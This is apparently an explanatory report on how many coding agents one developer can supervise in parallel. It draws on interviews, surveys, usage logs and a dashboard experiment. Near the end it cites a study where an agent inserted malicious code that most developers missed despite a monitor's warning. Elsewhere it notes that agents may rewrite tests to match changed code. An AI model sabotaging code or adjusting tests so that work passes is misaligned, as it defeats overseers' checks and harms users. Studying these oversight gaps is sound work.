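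Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team started, and was impressed by the working demonstrations, especially the copied services. He was less comfortable with McCarthy's suggestion that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, which Willison calculated as $20,000 a month. At that rate, three engineers would spend as much in a day as Sehn did in his week. Neither McCarthy nor Willison reports how often the finished software failed for its users, so the case for the factory rests mainly on its design and the demonstrations.

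### Fifty agents at Kiro, tens of thousands for Cherny

Larger companies have since reported running many agents without banning human review. Kathy Kam leads engineering for Kiro, a coding-agent product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 3 December 2026), Kam says one engineer on the team might run as many as 50 agents at once. These agents plan, write, review and fix code and open pull requests, so several may be working on the same feature.

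Kam's engineers do much of their work before the agents start. They divide the job so that agents don't get in each other's way, and they write down the team's conventions. Without this, Kam says, an agent tends to produce something that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else". The engineers are still responsible for making sure the output is right, but the figure of 50 doesn't show how much code they read to do that.

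The team also takes more care with decisions that are harder to reverse. Amazon calls a decision that is easy to reverse a two-way door and one that is hard to reverse a one-way door. Kiro's small extension apps are two-way doors, and Kam wants as many of them as possible. Kiro's memory between sessions is a one-way door, because it becomes hard to change once customers depend on it. Doerrfeld recommends tracking how often teams have to undo changes or prompt an agent again, since people can inflate counts of code and pull requests.

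Boris Cherny's figure of tens of thousands of agents is harder to interpret. He told a Fortune conference on 8 June that he had been managing perhaps a few hundred agents that morning, and that he reached the larger numbers only on some days (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). The headline says "at once", but Cherny's quoted words don't make clear whether he meant agents running together or the total for a day.

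Either way, he was counting subagents, since he described a Claude Code session as having other Claudes under it. If he had divided ten hours equally among 10,000 agents, each would have had 3.6 seconds of his attention. He must have dealt with far fewer conversations or summaries, but he didn't tell the audience how many, or which results he checked. He said that Claude Code does its own security review, and that he often wakes up to find it has already acted on several ideas.

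Cherny also said that Claude Code had led to an eightfold increase in the code written at Anthropic since the beginning of the year. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites what is probably the same figure from an Anthropic report, but as eight times as much merged code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2025. By that description the increase took much longer, and neither version measures how well the code works.

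### What the Claude Code team still reads

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, Cherny's colleagues on the Claude Code team, were more specific about human checks at a conference in July 2026. Willison (2026) published the transcript as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The most important parts of the product have code owners, who must approve any pull request that touches their part. They review every critical change to the core of Claude Code by hand, and they must also approve changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session. For changes to what Wu called the outer layers, Claude increasingly does the whole review.

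The team took more than six months to get this far. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing changes to certain files once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in them. If a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to a collection of test cases and improves the reviewer until it would catch the mistake. The team also uses these cases to check each new version of the reviewer and each new model. This is a more careful way to stop reading code than getting used to it turning out fine, which was the risk Willison had seen in his own work. Still, the team can only count issues that have been found, so a fault that both the reviewer and people missed wouldn't lower the reviewer's score until it caused an incident.

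People still check some things, such as changes to the system prompt. Wu said that even with a large set of tests, the team isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt improves the product. Some of what users dislike is hard to anticipate, such as Claude telling them it's time to go to sleep.

Wu also said that 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests came from an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat program Slack. A person can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports, and it will then propose a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. The 65% figure doesn't measure how many agents ran or how many of the pull requests people read.

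A month before the talk, Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) had listed other work that needs people: Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wanted lawyers to judge legal risk and specialists to review security-sensitive code. Anthropic advises customers to be more cautious than its own team is. In the setup described in its *AI in the PR review loop*, a code owner still has to approve each pull request, whatever the automated reviewer finds.

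### Clear targets and cheap mistakes

To run agents with little human reading, someone must be able to define success and test for it. This is easiest when a working program already exists. Shihipar argued that an old codebase is a specification, possibly the only complete one, and that rewriting software has therefore become a good idea if the tests are good. Anthropic rewrote Bun, the program that runs Claude Code, in another programming language, and Willison noted that the company seemed to have started shipping the new version to all users on 17 June.

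Agents have fewer clear targets when they build new products. Wu said that if she writes a detailed specification, a feature will usually behave as described, but the spacing may be off or the interface unpleasant to use. Anthropic gives new features to its own employees first and releases only the ones that enough employees keep using. This can show that a feature is bad even if nobody could have specified a good one, but it takes time and many willing testers.

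Mistakes also have to be easy to undo. When Gas Town merged faulty code into Dolt, a colleague could restore the repository because Sehn was watching and noticed immediately. If the online shop refunded too much on every return for a week, the developer could restore the old code in a minute, but the shop would have to decide whether to ask hundreds of customers to pay back the excess. StrongDM could withdraw a permission it had granted by mistake, but anyone who had used it would still know what they had read.

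A mistake gets harder to fix as more work comes to depend on it, and that work builds up faster when many agents are running. Yegge described two friends, each running about 20 agents, who got angry with a colleague for relying on two-hour-old information. The two friends had made six decisions in that time.

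## The case that extra agents cost people more than they return

Somebody had to make those six decisions in two hours and then remember them. People who doubt that extra agents are worth having tend to start from this kind of work. Most of them use coding agents themselves and don't dispute how fast agents write code. But when a developer adds a fifth agent, the same developer still has to decide what it should build, judge the result and understand how it fits with everything else.

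In October 2026 the programmer Adam Tornhill wrote that someone running five agents in parallel is juggling more like 50 tasks. Martinelli (2026) agrees in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, and adds that more agents don't make a developer faster if each one needs the developer's decisions.

### When another agent slows the person down

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out that starting an agent takes one sentence, but finishing its work means checking the result and reconciling it with the other agents' changes. One person has to do all of that, one piece at a time. Osmani compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the steps of a job that must happen one after another limit how much extra processors can speed it up.

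In the earlier example, each change takes 30 minutes of agent work and 10 minutes of checking, so checking is a quarter of the total. Adding agents can therefore make the developer at most four times as fast as someone who uses one agent and waits for it, and three agents are enough to reach that limit.

That limit alone would make a fourth agent useless but harmless. Extra agents reduce output only if they also slow down the checking. Osmani thinks they do, because going back to an agent means recalling its task, the approach it chose and the earlier decisions that restrict what it can do now. *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, by alexriosme, gives the example of a developer who returns to a database change after twenty minutes and sees three tables but can't remember why there are three.

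Suppose this recall adds five minutes to each check when a developer runs two agents. The developer can then check four changes an hour, which is exactly what two agents produce. If a third agent raises the extra time to ten minutes, the developer can check only three. These numbers are invented, but the case against extra agents depends on something like this happening.

Some people report that extra agents slowed their own work. *Stop Multitasking. Parallel Agent Workflows Are Making You Slower* describes a developer who ran separate tasks in separate worktrees for months and was faster with one agent. Anthropic's Opus model took 50 to 80 seconds to respond, which is hardly long enough to get into another problem. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a different problem, which Francesco Bonacci, founder of the software company Cua AI, described in February 2026. His agents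 left him free to think of new projects, which he handed to more agents, until he had a pile of half-finished work and was shipping less. Each account covers only one person's own work, and the waits in the first were unusually short.

### Osmani's comprehension debt

A developer can avoid the slowdown by checking the agents' work less carefully. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, thinks this is what usually happens and that it doesn't feel like failure. Someone starts the morning with two agents, adds a third and a fourth, and by noon is accepting whatever they produce. Osmani argues that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand. They may know that four agents are running and that the tests pass without knowing how any of the four changes works.

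*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses that term for the gap between the code a system contains and the code that any person understands. Nobody notices the gap at first, because the program runs and the team is merging more than ever. The problem appears later, when somebody has to change the code and doesn't know what else relies on it. A developer running one session has a fair chance of noticing that they no longer follow the work, but with four sessions the gap grows in all of them at once, and it is hard to tell which is worst.

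Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, calls much the same thing cognitive debt. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February, she writes that even if agents write code that is easy to understand, the people involved may have "simply lost the plot". Her example is a team of students who, by the seventh week of a project, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. As Osmani retells it, no one on the team could explain why they had made their design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and this was a bigger problem than messy code.

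Osmani relies heavily on automated tests in his own projects but doesn't think they can close the gap. Nobody writes a test to check that an item doesn't turn completely transparent when a user drags it, because nobody imagines that it might. An agent that changes how a program behaves may also rewrite hundreds of tests to match, and passing them then shows only that the tests and the code agree. He also objects to reading the specification instead of the code. Two engineers who follow the same specification will build programs that differ in many visible ways, and a specification that settled every difference would be about as long and complicated as the program.

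His best evidence is a randomised trial by Anthropic with 52 software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without one, but scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, which is worrying for anyone who expects to catch agents' mistakes. However, the engineers were learning a library, not supervising several agents, and a quiz can't measure whether missing knowledge harms a team months later. The students' project addresses that question more directly, but it is a single case.

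### Which changes somebody has to understand

Even Osmani doesn't want people to study everything. He has agents prove the routine parts of their work with tests and screenshots, and he expects two agents on new architectural problems to exhaust a person sooner than four on well-defined migrations. A prototype that the developer soon throws away leaves no debt, so the argument is much stronger for code that other people depend on and that someone will have to change.

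Willison draws a similar line, but in Heavybit's *The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, an interview from spring 2026, he said it takes years of experience to recognise which code is close enough to security to need review. He also said he had learned what he could leave to Claude 4.6, but then version 4.7 came out and he didn't know how long it would take to trust it. Anyone who saves time by not reading code therefore has to spend some of that time learning what each new model can be trusted with.

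In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026), James Phoenix accepts that the gap exists but rejects the remedy. He thinks developers should make understanding easy to regenerate and get it when they need it, since "debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt". This is partly right, since Tim Sehn had Claude diagnose a faulty database whose code he had never read. But Sehn knew what to ask for because of his long experience with Dolt.

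An agent is also more reliable at working out what code does than why somebody wanted it that way. If the online shop never refunds delivery charges, that may be a policy or a mistake, and the code looks the same either way. The student team had lost this kind of knowledge. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, thinks AI might help teams record their intentions and keep a shared understanding, though in February she was still asking readers for practices that worked in real teams.

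If nobody understands the code, someone other than the person who ran the agents may have to deal with its problems. A developer working alone will eventually have to deal with their own unread code, but one at a company might merge a returns system and move to another team, leaving a colleague to find out why adding gift cards breaks it.

The burden on reviewers comes much sooner. *More Code, More Chaos* (Sev, 2026) describes seven months of using Claude with a software team. Engineers had more pull requests to review on more subjects, switched between them constantly, and had less time to write code or think critically. A developer with five agents could feel more productive while slowing down everyone else.

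### Worn out by 11 a.m.

In an interview on Lenny's Podcast published on 2 April 2026, Willison said he could set four agents to work on four different problems and be "wiped out for the day" by 11 a.m. According to the transcript (Lenny's Newsletter, *An AI state of the union*, 2026), he blamed the limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once, which applies even to someone who doesn't review everything. He had noticed the exhaustion especially since November 2025, when better models made agents more reliable.

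He also knew people who were losing sleep. They stayed up an extra half hour to give their agents more to do, then woke at four in the morning. He hoped this was a novelty effect, since agents had been really good for only four or five months.

In the same interview, Willison also said he was enjoying himself enormously and had more free time, although he was too tired to feel rested by it. Interruptions disrupted him less than they used to, because programming had once required two to four hours of quiet and now he needed two minutes every now and then to tell an agent what to do next. Whether being worn out by 11 outweighs these benefits depends on how much he had done by then and whether he could stop.

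Pawel Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, published on 22 October, describes three or four months of using agents, subagents and automated workflows for almost everything. On some days he had more than 50 threads open. He got more done than ever before and, for a couple of months, loved it.

He first lost his energy for the evening. After a week of this work, he preferred watching something to playing a strategy game, because even a game took mental effort. By the end of each week he felt as if he had been in meetings the whole time. He blamed the tiredness on making about a hundred small decisions a day, with a change of subject after each one.

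His setup already left most decisions to agents. They did the work and often found the background to a task themselves, so he mostly tested and approved the results. He wrote that one check was easy but fifty a day were too much, which would be about one every ten minutes over eight hours. He also connected the experience to his ADHD, which made running so many threads attractive at first and then overwhelming, so other people may respond differently.

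In response, Jozefiak began rebuilding his work around making decisions and giving creative direction, with as little clicking and copying as possible, and he was still doing so in October. The change should spare him some dull work, but the decisions were what had tired him, so it will help only if he also makes fewer of them.

People may not notice the strain while they are working. Struyf (2026) writes in *The AI chaos beast in your head* that he recognised it only during two weeks of cycling, when his thoughts slowed down. He learned from a colleague afterwards that he wasn't the only one.

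### Research on strain

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar pattern when they studied how generative AI changed work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed people on site two days a week and interviewed about forty, from engineering, product, design and operations. They published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026.

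Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that work had intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, so work filled what used to be breaks. They also kept several threads going at once, and some ran multiple agents. People talked about momentum while prompting, but looking back over a longer period, some described feeling busier and less able to switch off.

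The study covers AI use in general, and parallel agents are only one part of it. Its observations can show how work spreads into the evening, but it has no comparison group and doesn't measure the size of the effect. Press reports have also made the findings sound more definite than they are. Rogelberg writes that the extra workload led to burnout and made the company less efficient in the long run, whereas Ye said that constant switching can impair judgement over time.

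The main figures come from a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies, which the consulting firm BCG conducted for an article in the same magazine, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Among those who used AI, 14% said yes. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives 18% for software engineers and 26% for people in marketing. Those who said yes could have had this fatigue once or every working day, and they had to judge the cause of their tiredness as well as report it.

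Surveyed workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are moderate, and people who oversee AI closely may have harder jobs to begin with. The Decoder reports that direct oversight of AI agents was the strongest driver of strain, and Axios lists people who oversee several agents among those most at risk. These are the survey's most relevant findings on parallel coding agents. The percentages compare workers by amount of oversight, so they can't show how strain changes between one agent and five.

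People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. This doesn't support a limit of three agents, because the result is based on how many different tools people used, not how many agents they ran at once. A developer running ten Claude Code sessions is using one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, a translator, a meeting recorder and an image generator, one at a time, is using four.

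Surveys of the whole workforce probably include few people who work like Jozefiak. He cites a PwC survey in which 22% of nearly 50,000 workers used generative AI every day, and guesses that only 3% to 5% run many agents in parallel.

### What people have tried

Osmani gives background agents isolated tasks, which often need him only at the end, and does tasks that are mostly judgement, such as a strange bug, one at a time. Julien Danjou, in *The human is the new bottleneck*, likewise deliberately runs a single agent when he has real thinking to do. Both say this works for them, though as with Willison's side jobs, the tasks left to agents may not be the ones that matter most.

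Martinelli's answer is to write a specification that settles most decisions before the agent starts. He sells training in this method. Osmani agrees that a clear brief means fewer questions later, though he doubts that specifications can replace review. The person still makes the decisions, but can make most of them at once while thinking about one task.

Longer unattended runs also reduce the switching. Willison told Heavybit that harder projects are easier to run in parallel, because an agent that works for ten minutes leaves him ten minutes for something else. He said he could now make progress on two or three projects at once. A person running four agents gets 24 results an hour if each run takes ten minutes, but only four if each takes an hour. Longer runs help as long as the person doesn't use the free time to start more agents. Jozefiak's agents needed nothing from him mid-task, but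 he ended up with fifty results to check.

Several people have tried setting times for review. Danjou lets a few agents finish and then reviews their work in one pass, which has helped him more than any tool he has installed. Osmani decides how long a session will last before starting any agents. For a two-hour session with three threads, he chooses tasks he can review in 30 minutes each, or 90 minutes in total. He believes three threads give him more code he is willing to merge than six half-supervised ones, and his usual limit is three or four.

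Batching suits finished work better than questions from agents in the middle of a task. In April, Osmani wrote that such questions can't wait in a queue like email, and in May he recommended letting finished work pile up. These can both be true, because a finished change loses little by waiting an hour, while an agent waiting for an answer does nothing in that time and one heading the wrong way gets further off course. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, also recommends fixed periods for review and reports that partner teams found such rules useful, but gives no measurements. The Berkeley researchers suggest batching updates that aren't urgent and protecting time for concentration, but they haven't tested either practice.

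In the controlled experiment by Long and colleagues, a planning and monitoring tool made agents easier to track and reduced switching, but participants didn't feel significantly more in control. They also ran one more agent on average at their busiest, so they used some of the saved effort to take on more work. BCG found less brain fry where managers gave training and support. The training may have helped, or employees at well-run companies may simply be less tired.

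According to Willison (2026), Steve Yegge reported in February that he needed more sleep, and thought four hours of agent work a day was a more realistic pace. An employee can't easily set that pace alone. Yegge imagined someone who is the only AI user at their company and works eight hours a day at ten times the normal rate. In his example, the employer gets all the benefit while the employee gets exhausted. Ye warned that when people take on extra work voluntarily, their employer can gradually come to expect it. A developer who finishes what used to be a full day's work by 11 and goes home may then seem to be working only part of the day.

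## How many sessions people handled and where their attention ran out

Usage logs suggest that few people who use coding agents run even three sessions at once. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the analytics company Jellyfish, counted how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at the same time over 30 days. It found that 84% of users never had more than two, 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more.

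Few of the people who never had two sessions running at once can have used agents long enough to find out how many they could supervise, though. Their median active time was 0.7 hours for the month, compared with 32.5 hours among those who reached four or more sessions at once.

Even the heavier users spent over 80% of their active time with only one session running. Jellyfish Research suspects that people can't pay proper attention to more than one or two. However, a session waiting for its user probably doesn't count as active, so a developer with one agent working and three waiting for answers would appear to have only one. Most of these users' work may also have come one task at a time. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they exclude subagents.

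Cursor's logs also show that heavy users were much more likely than ordinary users to run agents in parallel. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that 86.6% of the most engaged users started an agent while another was running at least once in four weeks, and 40.4% did so while two others were running. For users between the median and the top tenth, the shares were 25.2% and 3.1%.

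*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. All six authors were OpenAI employees or contractors. The paper's figures for OpenAI's own staff are a better guide to the upper end, because the company doesn't limit their usage. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock or seven working for ten hours. That total includes only work that a person started interactively, not scripted batches. Some of these people must have run more than seven agents at busy moments, but an average of seven is modest for the heaviest users at a company with no usage limits.

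Surveys are harder to interpret because they use the word "agent" loosely. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of those who used agents, 69% had a single-agent setup, 17% used several specialised agents, and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. A developer with three separate Claude Code sessions might reasonably have reported a single-agent setup.

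Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) reports a survey of 554 engineers and engineering leaders that spring. The question above the chart is how many agents "your team" is running, and the median answer was five, the mean 10.7 and the highest 256. Temporal, which sells software for coordinating agents, describes five as the number the median respondent uses, but a team of five people with one agent each would also answer five.

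### Three sessions at Microsoft Research

People who regularly run parallel sessions are a better test of how many a person can handle. In mid-June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, ten of whom had run parallel sessions more than 30 times. On average, the group spent 45% of its coding time with several sessions, 49% with one, and 6% without AI.

Eight of the 14 people usually had three sessions open, and most stayed between two and four. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight. One of them, an engineering manager, also had a separate workflow that used 20 cloud sessions, each handling a small, isolated issue.

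Many of the developers' difficulties involved memory. The engineering manager could concentrate on one window, but when they returned to another, they couldn't remember or even find what they had told the agent to do. Another developer kept everything on a single screen to keep track of it. A third, who compared running three sessions to being a quarterback, sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one.

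Long and colleagues grouped the ways people coped into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. The developers planned before opening a second session. They broke large goals into manageable tasks, and commonly chose one main task to follow closely and others to look at later. They also told each agent which files mattered, what constraints applied and what would count as success. Nine developers had made such instructions reusable.

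Isolating means keeping the sessions from interfering with each other. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch the same output, and two were more cautious and ran parallel sessions only in separate projects. The need for isolation limits the number of sessions even when people have attention to spare, because a project may not have five tasks that can proceed separately.

Seven developers logged each session's decisions and results in text files so they wouldn't have to rely on memory. They could read the file when they returned to a session, or give it to the next session as background. One developer who read a lot of these files said, "I'm not looking at code." The notes make it easier to resume a session, but a developer who reads only the notes will miss anything they leave out.

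The developers monitored their sessions mostly by arranging windows. Ten of them kept every session in view. Some of these ten split the screen among two to four sessions, which made the text too small to follow in detail. The other four developers gave each session a full screen and switched between them. Both groups often missed updates when they looked away.

Triaging means deciding which session needs attention next. The developers responded to four signals: an agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking too long, such as a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes but was still running after ten. They often relied on a spinner stopping, which can mean that the agent is done or that it is stuck. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which leave an agent idle until somebody responds.

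### A dashboard that raised the number by one

If people stop at three sessions partly because they can't see what the agents are doing, a better display should let them run more. Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to support the five practices. Besides the planning screen described earlier, it has a logger that summarises each session and a dashboard with a card for every task. The card is blue while the agent works, green when the agent reports that it has finished, and blinking yellow when the agent needs something, with the agent's question beside it. The tool used GPT-5.6 Sol for planning and for spotting sessions that needed help, and GPT-5 mini for the summaries.

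The experiment took place in mid-August 2026 with 16 developers from the same company. All had tried parallel sessions, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small, unfinished apps, one for dating and one for shopping. They had ParallelPilot for only one of the apps, and the researchers varied the order and which app was paired with the tool. Everyone used GitHub Copilot as the coding agent for both apps. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions, create worktrees and keep notes.

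| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt they could comfortably supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
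| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, but the others were.

With ParallelPilot, people ran almost one more agent at their busiest and finished 63% more tickets per minute. The tasks left little room for a bigger increase in agents. Of the six tickets for each app, two needed changes to the same file and another two depended on each other, so at most four could sensibly start together. The average peak of 3.25 agents is close to that limit, so the experiment can't show whether the same people could have followed six or eight. The number of finished tickets was also capped at six, and 14 of the 16 people finished all six with ParallelPilot.

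The figure of 4.00 is a prediction by people who had just used the tool for 20 minutes or less. But the experiment may understate the benefit of good planning. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they used what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, for example by asking the agent which tickets shared a file. That would have narrowed the difference between the two conditions.

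ParallelPilot made it much easier for people to notice that an agent needed help, but they felt no better at helping. An agent working steadily on the wrong solution looks much like one working on the right solution on a dashboard. One participant said they tended to keep going and were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

Some of the effort that ParallelPilot removed had been useful. Two participants said that checking sessions by hand made them work out again what each agent was doing, which reinforced their memory of it. Another felt that they were giving up their "internal representation" of the work when they used the tool. A developer with good notes and a clear dashboard might therefore run more agents while knowing less about each.

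### The checking that the experiment left out

Nobody in the experiment had to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. Long and colleagues lightly checked that each finished ticket matched a real change in the code, but didn't measure whether participants understood the changes or could have found mistakes in them.

This greatly affects the 63% figure. At the average rates, a ticket took 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket had also needed five minutes of review, the totals would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would have shrunk to about 20%. People could have recovered some of that time by reviewing one ticket while agents worked on others, but they would have had less attention for the dashboard.

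The experiment also didn't test sessions that last several hours or that someone returns to the next morning. Long and colleagues acknowledge that 20 minutes is short enough for people to remember most of what each session was doing. Their interviewees had lost track of instructions in longer work, so the experiment probably makes switching look easier than it is.

Developers may miss a lot when they check an agent's work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice that the agent had inserted malicious code. When a monitor displayed a warning, 56% still accepted the code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it. Deliberate sabotage is presumably harder to spot than an ordinary bug, but accepting code despite a warning suggests that people weren't checking carefully.

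### Approving without a close look

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who used coding agents and asked about this kind of checking. The researchers, mostly at North Carolina State University, ran the survey in August and September 2026.

Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding for 58% of respondents. Similar shares said the same about understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right (57%). A tool like ParallelPilot helps mainly with tracking, so developers would still have the other two problems. The tracking question also groups files, sessions and agents together, so someone with one agent that had edited 40 files could have given the same answer as someone with five sessions.

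Of the respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. This may be because a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40, according to figures that Long and colleagues cite. At those speeds, five minutes of an agent's output would take at least 17 minutes to read. Agents spend much of their time running tests and looking through files, so the real gap is smaller, but a single busy agent could still keep one reader fully occupied.

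Many of the developers checked less to keep the work moving. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a file, without checking it closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Reading the finished code may not reveal damage from these actions, because a command can delete data without changing the program.

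Developers who reviewed code closely were hardly more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also did not compensate by reviewing the remaining requests more closely. In 48 of the 77 comparisons Wu and colleagues made, more autonomy was associated with more approval without close review.

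The survey's most relevant result on parallel work is that developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.24). This fits Osmani's point that people check less carefully as they add agents. Another possible explanation is that people who struggle to understand the code find all monitoring harder.

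Developers also differed a lot in how much they let agents do alone. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, for only 2%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and autonomy isn't the same as the number of sessions a developer runs. Still, if two developers supervise an agent so differently on the same task, the same recommended number of sessions won't suit both.

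All of this is self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. Most respondents came through LinkedIn posts and referrals, and the rest from a paid survey panel. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 responses they received, mainly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Of the remaining respondents, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. Half of the sample said this and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

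### Finished work waiting for a person

Superset makes software for running agents side by side. In *managing coding agents in parallel*, it reports that its own developers can reliably manage five to seven agents at a time, but that most of those agents spend longer waiting for review than working.

In that case, a developer with six agents has, on average, fewer than three working at a time. Adding a seventh would mostly lengthen the wait. Superset gives no timings and sells a product meant to fix this problem, but it has some reason to be candid because it wants each developer to manage 100 agents by the end of 2026. It thinks better models wouldn't be enough, since somebody still has to review each agent's code, give feedback and decide what it should do next.

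The company plans to cut the time a person spends on each result. Other agents would review and test the work first, and one of them would keep it from the developer until it was finished or truly stuck. The developer would then open a running preview with a summary of the changes, and answer multiple-choice questions instead of typing. The company writes that a developer can now spend 15 minutes catching up on half-finished work, only to repeat feedback they have already given a dozen times. Better preparation should help with that, but it is harder to be sure that a shorter review still catches the important mistakes.

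Anthropic's Claude Code team has had a similar experience. According to Anthropic, Fiona Fung told a conference in 2026 that writing code, writing tests and reorganising old code rarely slow the team down any more, and that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security. How people keep up with reviews is one of the most common questions Fung gets from other engineering leaders. Fung also warned that the volume of changes can strain the systems that build and test them, so developers may sometimes be waiting for builds and tests.

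The best independent evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. As the company approached its target, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before.

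AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. The delay was smaller than a doubled workload might suggest, partly because the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. More of the remaining reviews were also approvals without a comment. At those rates, a team that went from 100 pull requests a month to 200 would see the number with no human review rise from 11 to 64.

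He and colleagues didn't measure how many sessions each developer ran, so the extra work may have come from one fast agent per person or from several. The added pull requests also tended to be larger, which could explain some of the longer reviews. But even with generous access to AI tools and no limit on tokens at the company, reviewers didn't just keep falling further behind. Automated review took over much of the work, and within months it covered more pull requests than people did.

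In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) reports a much bigger slowdown in commercial data from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The median duration of a review rose more than fivefold (by 441.5%), and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. But the average review time and the wait for the first review only about doubled, so the 441.5% figure depends heavily on what Faros counts as duration. Osmani takes the figures seriously but notes that Faros sells products in this market.

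Agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects seem to be merged faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge in every month of the study. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from all five agents it covered were merged faster on average, even though those from four of the agents drew more comments than people's.

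One explanation is that agents get smaller and more focused jobs. Another is that fewer people review the results. The first of these studies found that agents' pull requests were less likely to receive a review, although the gap was narrowing, and a change merged without review spends very little time in a queue. The figures are therefore compatible with the company data, where the 20% delay applied only after a person had started to review. They also mean that time to merge is a poor measure of whether people are keeping up.

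### Why the counts differ so much

People who answer their agents' questions and look at the results report fairly similar numbers of sessions. Jesse Vincent had six to eight open in September 2025, Microsoft's interviewees usually had three in June 2026, and Osmani's limit that year was three or four. The later numbers are no higher, though models improved a great deal in that time. Developers may have used the improvement to give each agent harder work, or the models may have got better at things that weren't limiting how many sessions people could handle, such as writing code without errors.

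The number of decisions people have to make seems to limit them more than the number of agents they run. The amount of code they read doesn't fully explain the limit either, since Steinberger and Nakazawa handled similar numbers of projects although Nakazawa read much more of the code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls human decision load the "binding constraint" on parallel work and says that three interactive sessions that ask frequent questions feel like three colleagues interrupting at once. The engineering manager at Microsoft could run 20 sessions because each had a small, separate job. Jozefiak, with more than 50 threads, still had to judge the results.

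These comparisons involve different people doing different work, so they can't establish the maximum number of sessions one person can handle. That would take an experiment in which the same developers supervised three, six and twelve sessions for a full day and had to review what they merged. ParallelPilot's experiment came closest, but it used short tasks and few agents, and it didn't require review.

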